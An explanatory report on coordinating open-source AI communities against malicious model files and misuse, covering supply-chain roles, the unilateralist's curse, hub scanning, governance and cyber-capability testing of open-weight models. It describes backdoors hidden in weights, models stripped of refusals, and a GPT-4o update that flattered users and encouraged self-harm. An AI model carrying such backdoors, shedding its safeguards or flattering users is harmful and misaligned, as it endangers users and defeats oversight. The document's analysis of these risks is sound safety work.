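# How open-source AI communities can coordinate against malicious code and misuse

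## Who builds open AI and how harm enters

Open-source AI communities are loose networks of companies, researchers and hobbyists who publish AI models for anyone to download, change and build on. A laboratory can publish a model, a student can alter it, and a company that has never spoken to either can build the altered version into a product, all within a week. Harm can come through these networks too. Someone can hide malicious code in a file that other people download, or use a sound model to hurt people who never downloaded anything. No single authority can impose a fix, so the people who make, alter, host and use the models have to agree on one themselves.

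### Weights, and what "open" means

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer gradually adjusts these numbers using an enormous quantity of text or images, until the model's answers are good enough. Running the model means doing arithmetic with them, so anyone who has the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without further help from its maker.

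They can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, at a fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on who does it and why, according to *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a guide by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang that grew out of a 2024 workshop held by the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the code-hosting site GitHub. Researchers made the medical model Meditron by fine-tuning Meta's Llama, but the same technique can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

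Most of these models are called "open source" but are only open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Open-source AI in the strict sense also requires the training code and enough information about the training data for others to study the model properly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required information about training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the download histories of 851,000 models and found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

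The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the strict definition of open-source AI, argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that people who lack a model's data and code may be unable to audit, adapt or secure it fully, so the maker's undisclosed choices become everyone's defaults. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes access as a spectrum from systems a company keeps in-house, through paid access over the internet, to complete release of weights, data and code. For control over a model, the most important point on that spectrum is when the weights become downloadable, because until then the developer can still update, monitor or shut down the model.

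### Four roles

Srikumar and colleagues map a chain that runs from chip makers to users. Four of its roles matter most here. The original developer trains a model and publishes it, as Google does with Gemma. The modifier fine-tunes a model, shrinks it or merges it with another, and publishes the derivative. The host runs the site where both put their files. The application builder puts a model inside something people use, such as a chatbot or a coding tool. One organisation can hold several roles, and a host that also runs models for its visitors can monitor their use much as an application builder can. A closed company usually fills all four roles itself, which makes it simpler to say who is accountable but leaves outsiders with little to inspect.

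Hugging Face, an American company, is the main host. It had more than 18 million users in September 2026 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), up from 13 million in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026, spring review). By the end of November it held over 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million small hosted applications, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技). In August, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), relayed Hugging Face's own finding that 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. A safety measure that reached only those repositories would cover nearly all ordinary use, but an attacker needs only one victim and may be satisfied with a rarely downloaded model.

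The chip maker Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main host, for $12.93 billion. The deal should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and every make of hardware.

Modifiers are the least visible of the four groups and have grown fastest. According to Hugging Face, the share of downloads from developers with no company or institution behind them rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. It adds that people who compress, adapt and redistribute models now influence much of what a typical user can run. The number of derivatives is hard to establish. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that the Chinese company Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for its Qwen family, while the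 hub counted 151,448. Constellation Research quotes the hub's figure of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of 2026. No laboratory could review that many by hand.

### The life of one model

The laboratory that trains a hypothetical language model, Heron, has full control of it until release. Its staff know what went into the training data, and they can test the model, retrain it or cancel the launch. They then upload the weights to a hub with a licence and a model card, which describes how they made the model and what they intend it for. After that, they can see only the download count and what people post publicly. They can correct the card, upload a better version or delete the page, but they cannot change or delete copies that people have already downloaded. The hub's staff have more control over the page than the laboratory has over the released model,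 because they can scan the files, attach a warning or take the page down.

Heron is too big for a home computer, so a volunteer compresses it through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. This makes the file much smaller but somewhat reduces the model's quality. The volunteer uploads the result under their own account, often in a different file format. The laboratory had no say in this and cannot edit the new page. Anyone who downloads the small Heron is trusting a volunteer they may know only by username. If the volunteer, or an impostor with a similar username, has added something harmful to the file, the laboratory's good reputation does not protect the people who download it.

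A tag on the page can record Heron as the parent. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open models, uses these tags to trace families of derivatives. But the hub's records often lack ancestry and other details, so Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to supply them.

A second modifier now changes how Heron behaves. They may want better Portuguese, or they may want a stripped model, one that no longer refuses anything. Hubs differ over whether to host stripped models. Many modifiers publish only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works on top of the original. In *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on the hub, adapters make up 94,320 of 134,553 Qwen derivatives. The modifier works on their own machine or a rented one, where neither the laboratory nor the hub can observe the work. The modifier may not notice every effect of the change either. *Frontier Open-Weight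 AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint effort of the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

Documentation also deteriorates as developers adapt models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of family trees among 1.86 million models, found that model cards get shorter down the line of descent and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A laboratory's careful warning may be missing by the second generation.

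Next, another site copies the altered Heron. Its operators can see and delete only their own copy. If the first hub discovers a problem and removes the page, the copy stays up until somebody tells the second site's operators and they agree that there is a problem.

Finally, an application builder downloads Heron from the second site and loads it on a server. Any malicious code in the file then runs with whatever access the server allows. It would also have run on the machine of anyone who loaded the same file earlier. If the file is clean, the builder can read what users ask for, which no one before them could do. They can also filter the answers, close an account or swap the model for another. This oversight covers only their own product, so a person who runs the same file on a laptop has none.

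Suppose the laboratory finds a flaw in Heron and publishes a corrected version. A company that runs a closed model can roll out a fix to every customer at once, but Tse and colleagues observe that a fix to an open model works only where people further down the chain choose to adopt it. Some of them may not know that their model is derived from Heron. The laboratory knows how Heron was made, the modifier knows what changed, and the application builder knows how people use it, but none of them has a standing duty to tell the others. Srikumar and colleagues warn that in such a chain, often no one takes responsibility.

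### What publication changes

Zhang, following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties that set downloadable models apart:

- More people can get at the model.
- They can customise it more deeply.
- They can adapt and run it on their own machines.
- The developer cannot withdraw access.
- The developer cannot monitor or moderate use.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show that a developer can't recall a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It gave up that option with gpt-oss-120b when it published the model's weights. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times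 a month when the paper was written, and if something had gone wrong, OpenAI could have deleted the model's page and done little else. A developer can also ship the weights with separate filters that block harmful requests or answers, but anyone running the model can switch them off.

It is easy to exaggerate the difference between open and closed models. Users talk closed models into bad behaviour too, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override safeguards through the fine-tuning services some closed companies sell. Not everyone can run or retrain the largest open models, which requires expensive hardware and skill. But the skill need not be widespread, because one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

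### What openness gives

People want open models for the same properties that worry safety researchers. Anyone can check a developer's claims against the model itself. Some research into how models work internally is impossible without the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with opening a near-frontier model to independent safety research. Security teams can run an open model on their own machines, adapt it to their systems and use it to look for weaknesses, without sending sensitive details to an outside company. Hospitals can likewise use one without patient records leaving the building. Because nobody can recall a released model, people who build services on it don't have to worry that a supplier will withdraw it, reprice it or change it without telling them.

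Mozilla gives examples of AI projects that no large company was likely to build. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Cassava farmers in East Africa can check a leaf for disease with a phone camera, even without mobile coverage, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and released the weights, data and code together.

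Price also matters. 凤凰网科技 reported that Z.AI's open GLM-5.2, listed at $4.40 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, beat Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, listed at $50, in one test of web-page design. Hugging Face stresses that open models give governments independence, because a public body can adapt one to local data under its own laws, on hardware in its own country.

Several of these advocates have a commercial interest in open AI. Nvidia makes the chips, Z.AI publishes open models, and Hugging Face hosts them. But the benefits to the Māori broadcaster and the cassava farmers are real, and an assessment of any safety measure that would have stopped their work should count that loss. Tse and colleagues, who want stricter checks before the most capable releases, also start from the premise that open models have real benefits, and cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*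 for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

### Malicious code and misuse

Malicious code and model misuse have little in common except that both can begin with a downloaded model. A file can carry a virus even if the model in it refuses every dangerous request, and passing every virus scan doesn't show that a model's safeguards are intact.

Malicious code is code hidden in a model file, software package or add-on that attacks whoever loads it. It harms the builder or user who downloaded the file, along with anyone whose passwords or data were on the same machine. Everyone except the attacker wants it stopped, including hobbyists who think all safeguards are censorship. These hobbyists may be in more danger than safety researchers, because they are readier to download files from strangers. The evidence is in the file, so a host can scan for instructions that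 don't belong among a model's weights before anyone opens it. Once one person has confirmed that a file is malicious, others can recognise and block exact copies. Attackers disguise their code, however, so scanning can miss it.

Misuse occurs when someone downloads a working model and uses it to harm others, such as a woman whose face they put in a sexual image without her consent or a company whose network they break into. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Nearly everyone in open AI wants to stop people from making these images, but they disagree in good faith about much else, because a measure that hinders criminals often hinders legitimate users too.

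Detection is also harder. Makers of derivatives sometimes advertise an abusive purpose in the model's name or description, and a host can act on that. More often the file looks like any other and the harm happens later, on a private machine. The defences therefore have to be spread across several parties. For sexual images made without consent, Srikumar and colleagues assign measures to each role: developers screen the training data, developers and modifiers add filters, hosts remove models tailored to the purpose, and application builders detect abuse and take reports from users. Social media platforms, which sit outside the four roles, can limit how far the images spread.

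Backdoors resemble both malicious code and misuse. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model's weights, so that the model acts normally until a particular input triggers it. Casper and colleagues warn that long chains of modification give a single bad actor more chances to plant one. As with malicious code, the victim may be the person who loaded the model, and nobody defends the practice. But a backdoor is as hard to spot as misuse, because it is stored among billions of weights and adds no foreign code for a scanner to find.

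## Finding where independent builders can agree

Some safety measures fail if a single builder refuses to take part, while others work even if most builders ignore them. Suppose a thousand builders could each publish a derivative model that helps people make a biological weapon. Preventing this is a lone-dissenter problem, because if even one of them publishes, the restraint of the other 999 protects nobody. Scanning for malicious code is a shared-service problem, because two or three large hubs can protect most people who download models, even if smaller sites do nothing. Other measures are in each builder's own interest. Switching to a safer file format, for example, protects a builder the same day, whatever anyone else does.

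Solving a lone-dissenter problem requires restraint from everyone able to act, which is very hard to get from people who have never met. A shared service needs only a few willing operators, along with users who tolerate their rules. Where self-interest is enough, builders mostly need good tools and need to know those tools exist.

### One dissenter is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that lone-dissenter problems arise even among people who all mean well. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

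In the paper's model, an initiative has a true value to the world that nobody knows exactly. Each person estimates it with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate comes out above zero. If the true value is negative, each person has some probability p of making an error big enough to go ahead anyway. One person holds back with probability 1 − p, and all n people hold back with that probability multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore:

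1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and the group's average estimate may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic member decides. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose each builder has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding to publish a dangerous derivative. With 1,000 builders, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. With 10,000, it is over 99.99%. Reducing it to 1% with 10,000 builders would require each builder's chance of making this mistake to be about one in a million.

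These figures assume that every builder has the same p and decides independently. Neither is true of real communities, so the formula's estimate can be far too low or far too high. If 999 builders would never publish and one certainly will, the average p is still 0.1%, but publication is certain. Builders' inclinations may also rise and fall together. If nobody would consider publishing nine times in ten, but one time in ten a new tool or a persuasive argument gives everyone a 1% chance of doing it, the average is again 0.1%. The chance that at least one of 1,000 builders publishes is then only about 10%.

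10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified at least 1,055 makers of models stripped of their safeguards on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these makers, 61% published only one such model, but 22 made 31% of the originals, too many to be occasional errors of judgement. Makers also share tools. After one automated program came out in late 2025, production rose from about 89 original stripped models a month to about 338. A language model sorted the repositories and no human checked its accuracy, so the exact counts are uncertain, but misclassification is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

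Many of these makers also disagree with safety researchers about what counts as harm, whereas everyone in the model wants the same thing and differs only in their estimates. Better information can correct an estimate, but it will do less to persuade someone who thinks an AI model should never refuse its user.

Once someone publishes a stripped model, copying makes it hard to withdraw. 10a Labs found that others repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed form for home computers, and that three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies. One of those three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its files survive elsewhere. Because a few accounts do much of the repackaging that makes stripped models convenient to use, a hub that reached an understanding with them would affect far more of the supply than one that pursued a thousand makers, though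 it could not eliminate the supply.

### Ways out of the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. First, people can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Second, they can allow for the curse privately, by asking what it would mean if they were the only one in favour and requiring a higher estimated benefit before going ahead. In a version of the model where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. Third, they can keep their own opinion but let the group decide, through an existing law, a custom or a vote. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference the following February agreed on guidelines.

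Votes and pauses require a lot of communication. A hobbyist working alone can follow a simpler rule and publish only if most of the people able to publish the same thing would probably vote for it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the curse is not a flaw in all collective action, because agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. This is a fair correction to the theory, but it helps in practice only if nearly everyone is that careful, and the 22 busiest makers of stripped models give little reason to expect that.

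The curse also works in reverse. If a safety standard needs everyone's consent, one person's mistaken objection can block it. By the same formula, if 1,000 builders each have a 0.1% chance of wrongly objecting, a good standard fails 63% of the time. A community that waits for unanimity before adopting a scanner or a reporting rule will therefore wait too long.

Deferring to the majority can prevent useful actions. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and that much progress has come from people whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* openly defends acting alone, and complains that people cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. An example from open-source AI is EleutherAI, a volunteer research group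 formed in 2020 to build a public counterpart to GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had kept private. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that the group's founders wanted to support open research and keep the dangers of such models from being hidden from the public. If they had deferred to OpenAI's judgement, outsiders would have had less to study.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. Neither point settles how much deference open-source AI needs. But the unilateralist's curse is worse when an action can't be undone, as with publishing weights. It therefore makes sense to ask builders to defer on the few releases that could do severe harm and to leave them free on the rest.

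### What a few shared services can do

Suppose that one hub carries 90% of all model downloads and its scanner catches 90% of malicious files. Of every 100 downloads that would have delivered malicious code, 90 go through the hub, which stops 81 of them. Nine get past the scanner and ten happen on other sites, so 19 still deliver it. Catching 99% of malicious files would cut that to about 11. Persuading other sites to use the same scanner until it covered 99% of downloads would have the same effect.

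These numbers are invented, and they leave out attackers' reactions. Real attackers would move to the unscanned sites or learn to fool the scanner, so more than 19% of the exposure would remain. Even so, a small site that refuses to scan endangers only its own visitors, since people don't go looking for a virus. People who mean to misuse a dangerous model will go looking for it, so one small site that hosts it can supply everyone who wants it.

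Safe defaults work for a similar reason. Most people take what is easiest to get. 10a Labs found that 30% of 1,643 applications built on stripped models used a single family of models. It attributes this mainly to the family's place in the library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, where installing one takes a single command. The number of new applications also began to climb in mid-2025, as Ollama matured and months before the surge in stripped models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that what a library offers first can matter more than how many alternatives exist. Maintainers can use the same habit by making the safer version of a model the default.

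Developers who use open models have their own reasons to want safer products, but they need components that work together and someone to maintain them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, reports that a lack of standards makes safety measures slower and more expensive to build. The problem is worse for these developers, since most closed models sold over the internet come with some filters built in. The proceedings add that where regulation is missing or unsettled, fear for their reputation is often a key reason developers take safety measures.

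### What contributors think they owe others

Contributors' own sense of responsibility matters most where neither a shared service nor self-interest is enough. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven people involved in an open-source project that makes deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. They chose the project as an extreme case because an earlier study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without consent. The eleven included lead developers, moderators, hobbyists and professional video makers, and all identified as men. The project had publicly condemned unethical uses, and one of its leaders circulated the interview invitation, so the participants were probably more conscientious than deepfake makers in general.

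Their reasoning began with what the free software movement calls Freedom 0, the right to run a program for any purpose. The project's licence guaranteed this right, and the leaders described it as a constraint on them, although one of them had helped to choose the licence. Changing the licence later would have required the agreement of many anonymous past contributors. Participants also thought technical limits were pointless, because anyone can remove them from open code. One leader feared that adding a filter against pornography would make things worse, because users would move to a copy that lacked not only the filter but also the moderators and rules that discouraged abuse.

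One participant disagreed, arguing that people who want abusive videos mostly want a quick result, so a built-in restriction would stop many of them, though it would not stop very good programmers. The study did not test which of them was right. His argument is plausible for people acting alone, but the leader's is stronger where one skilled person can publish the altered version for everyone else.

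Many participants also thought that deepfake technology would spread whatever they did. "This genie's out of the bottle," said one. The unilateralist's curse seems to support them. If one of 1,000 builders drops out, the chance that somebody publishes falls only from 63.23% to 63.19%. But that calculation leaves out when the tool appears, how well it works and how many people can use it, and this project's leaders were working hard to make theirs better and easier to use. Some participants accepted that stopping would delay the technology, which can benefit the people it would harm.

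The leaders were less helpless than they claimed. They could not stop anyone from running the software, but they could refuse to help. Good deepfakes were hard to make, so users came to the project's forum and chat server for advice, and moderators banned those who asked how to make pornography. They treated this as a decision about their own unpaid time, which did not conflict with Freedom 0. Still, one leader admitted ignoring signs of pornographic use in crash reports because the reports helped improve the software.

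Outside pressure also influenced them. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put its page behind a login. One leader said that the project published its ethical statement in response, and that it adopted a code of conduct because GitHub required one before it would remove the login. Widder and colleagues did not measure whether any of this reduced abuse, but the case shows that a project that can't control its users may still change its own behaviour when it depends on a platform.

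The study distinguishes harms caused by faulty code from harms caused by how people use working code. Openness is good at exposing faulty code, because anyone can inspect it and trace a bad line to its contributor. One participant recalled somebody hiding a cryptocurrency miner in a closed-source deepfake app, which is easier to do when outsiders can't read the code. But publishing code doesn't show what people later do with it.

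EleutherAI relied even more heavily on its members' sense of responsibility. It ran as a chat server that anyone could join, and nearly all its research was in public view. Phang and colleagues, who were members, write that it had worked on AI safety from the start and thought seriously about its major releases. They acknowledge that it could not give every conversation the same scrutiny, so it trusted members to be careful with potentially harmful information. Volunteers also lost interest, delivered late or failed to deliver. This is a more serious problem for a safety measure that depends on someone being available, such as a rota for answering reports of malicious files, than for a research project.

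More recent interviews suggest that builders often neglect safety work because nobody seems to want it. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers in the United States and Europe who publish generative models. Several doubted that the formal documentation responsible-AI researchers recommend belonged in open source, where people prefer to ask the model's maker in a chat channel. One team had removed material from its training data at the owners' request and tested its model for offensive output, but received no positive feedback when it described this work. Another developer, asked about leaving out his model's limitations, wondered why anyone would want to share their weaknesses.

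Developers were also unsure who should test for biases and report them. Some thought this was up to the people who made the original dataset or model, and others left testing to whoever built the final application. A careful model card mostly benefits people who later use the model, so developers will not write one out of self-interest alone. They did write them when they had support. At one developer's organisation, an ethics team tested the model and helped to write the section on its risks, the only section that developers had not written themselves.

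Even the word "safety" can cause misunderstanding. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) asked people who build software on existing models about "AI safety" and found that they took it to mean concrete technical failures. These developers will probably respond better to a request to check a file before loading it, or to report a model that leaks passwords, than to an appeal to act responsibly.

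### Can open AI govern itself?

Shared norms last longer when a community can uphold them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had avoided ruining them, often without a government or private owner in charge. Her *Beyond Markets and States* (2009) reports experiments in which simply letting participants talk to one another reduced overuse, contrary to game theory's predictions. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* listed eight features of arrangements that had lasted. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) examined 91 studies of these features and found strong support for them. There is less evidence from digital communities. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) notes that researchers have made only limited use of the features to study such communities, with Wikipedia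 and the web-publishing software Drupal among the exceptions.

*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* summarizes eight principles, four of which bear directly on open AI. Everyone should know who belongs to the community. The people who monitor behaviour should be users themselves or answer to users. Penalties should fit the seriousness of the offence, and members should have a place where disputes can be heard quickly and cheaply.

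Almost no open-source AI community has clear membership. EleutherAI had no formal members, and people belonged if they said they did. A hub has accounts, but someone it bans can return under another name or publish elsewhere. Monitoring is partial, because anyone can inspect a public file but nobody can watch what happens on a private computer. A hub's own monitors also answer to the company that employs them.

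Penalties exist, but each applies only on the site that imposes it. A hub can attach a warning to a page, restrict it, remove it or ban its owner, but a banned person keeps every model they have downloaded. Some communities skip the milder steps. The deepfake project's rules threatened an immediate ban for even discussing sexual content. Dispute resolution is the weakest of the four. The deepfake project's leaders complained that a rival which linked to a pornography site had apparently escaped the restrictions they faced, and they had no shared forum where they could raise the complaint. Widder and colleagues recommend that platforms publish clear policies on harmful uses and enforce them consistently. This would remove some of these grievances, but there would still be nobody to settle a dispute between two sites.

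Fishing communities also differ from open AI in who is harmed when the rules fail. Overfishing reduces the future catch of the same people who make the rules. Malicious code is fairly similar, because its targets are builders. But the victims of misuse are mostly outsiders, so a community could meet all of Ostrom's conditions and still decide to ignore those victims. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar problem with their own proposal for a vote, which is that it might be wrong to count only the people able to act when millions of others would live with the result. Outsiders, such as groups that represent victims of sexual deepfakes, therefore need some say in rules on misuse.

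Ostrom's eighth feature offers a more practical way to start. Large systems that last tend to have several layers, with small groups running their own affairs inside bigger ones. Some open-source software already works this way. *Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (2023) describes the incubator of the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. The incubator has mentored more than 300 projects since 2002, each with its own management committee working within the foundation's policies. Open AI as a whole has no such foundation, but projects and hubs can act without waiting for the rest of open AI to agree. A project can decide who may approve changes, and a hub can set penalties and hear appeals for everything it hosts.

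## Judging how much a release adds to misuse

Builders can hold back the few releases that could do severe harm only if somebody can tell which ones those are. People can misuse almost any capable model to do some damage, as they can a search engine, so the useful measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. Scammers have been able to write convincing emails with AI for several years, so another model that can do this adds very little risk. A model that can turn a web browser flaw into a working attack may add a great deal, depending on who could already do that.

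### Choosing what to compare

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a method for assessing this added risk. An assessor names a specific threat, then works out how much of it exists without open models and how well present defences cope. The assessor then asks what evidence there is that open models make the threat worse, how easily people could defend against the added risk, and how uncertain the estimate is. Much depends on naming a threat narrow enough to measure. "Cyber risk" is too broad, but an assessor can find out roughly how often people with little skill now break into small companies.

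Suppose 1,000 such attackers each try to break into one company a month. With the tools and open models they already have, 2% of attempts succeed. A developer is about to publish a stronger model that would raise this to 5%. An equally strong closed model exists, but its safeguards and account checks block 800 of the attackers, leaving 200 who can use it. Without the release, there are 800 × 2% + 200 × 5% = 26 break-ins a month. With it, there are 1,000 × 5% = 50, so the release adds 24.

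An assessor who forgot about the closed model would estimate that the release added 30 break-ins, and one who assumed that everybody could already use the closed model would estimate zero. If defenders used the new weights to fix enough flaws to halve every attacker's chances, break-ins would fall to 25, one fewer than if the developer had published nothing. These figures are made up, but most of the dispute over cyber-capable models is about the real figures.

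The estimate also depends on how soon a comparable model would have appeared. If another laboratory would have published one five months later, this release accounts for five months of extra break-ins, or 120, and not for all later misuse of the weights. This is a reasonable way to count, but every developer can argue that another would soon have released a similar model, and if that excuse is always accepted, no developer is held responsible for the misuse.

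Comparing each new model only with the open models already available can hide an increase in risk that builds up over several releases. Five successive releases could each raise attackers' success rate by one percentage point, taking it from 2% to 7%, while each developer accurately reports a small increase. To notice this, a community has to also compare each new model with a fixed, older baseline.

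### Testing what a modifier could make

Testing a model as released measures what someone can get by downloading it and asking. Someone with the skill to modify the model can get more by removing its refusals and training it further on the task the assessor is worried about. In worst-case testing, the developer tries this privately before release.

OpenAI used a method it called malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss before publishing the model in 2025, and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, its researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve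 hidden text.

They then compared the trained model with other open and closed models. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

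OpenAI judged its release against a threshold it had set itself. The model fell short of o3, which was reassuring in the summer of 2025, but that result doesn't apply to the far more capable open models of 2026. The test design has aged better than the results because it evaluates the model that a determined person could make from the release.

Government testers have mostly not done this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, examined Z.AI's GLM-5.2 with its original refusals in place. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its findings on safeguards as a lower bound, because the testers measured only what somebody could get by prompting. Whether the model refused still depended heavily on the kind of request. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of the ten tasks in which it worked as an agent to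 develop an attack.

Full worst-case testing takes skilled staff and a lot of computing, and it would be unreasonable to demand it of the broadcaster who publishes a Māori speech model. Proportional evaluation, which Paskov and others discuss in a 2026 paper, matches the testing effort to the stakes. A volunteer who compresses a model could reasonably check only that it still refuses what the original refused. A developer whose new model is much less capable than existing open models could stop after a few public benchmarks. If the new model matches or beats them in a field where the harm could be severe, the developer has reason to go on to harder simulations and then to malicious fine-tuning. Someone who trains an existing strong model on attack code has reason to run these tests too, however small their operation, because they have already done part of the malicious fine-tuning.

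### How far open models trail closed ones

Most of the testing in 2026 has concerned cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, measures the gap between open and closed models in months. It takes a new open model, finds the closed model with about the same results, and counts back to the closed model's release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months for the leading open models of mid-2026, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

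AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. A data analyst who knows little about security could do some of them, while others would challenge someone with ten years' experience. Models got five attempts at each task. The second is a simulated company network, in which a model starts with a foothold and must work through the network on its own. One such network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

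| Open-weight model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls halfway through a network lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

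Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460, which many hobbyists could afford. For a small developer who wants to test a model this way, the bigger obstacle is needing experts to build the network.

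CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, but closed models had improved a lot in that time. CAISI used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, then has to write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to taking it over. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Reporting only that GLM-5.2 is four months behind, or only that it scored well under half as much as the best model, would give readers the wrong idea.

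In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were released. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, the latter slightly higher than CAISI had measured earlier that month. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

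In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts. The average understates the risk because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success, by the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse. Real attackers would not get ten attempts against a company that noticed the first one, but many companies would not notice.

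### GLM-5.3

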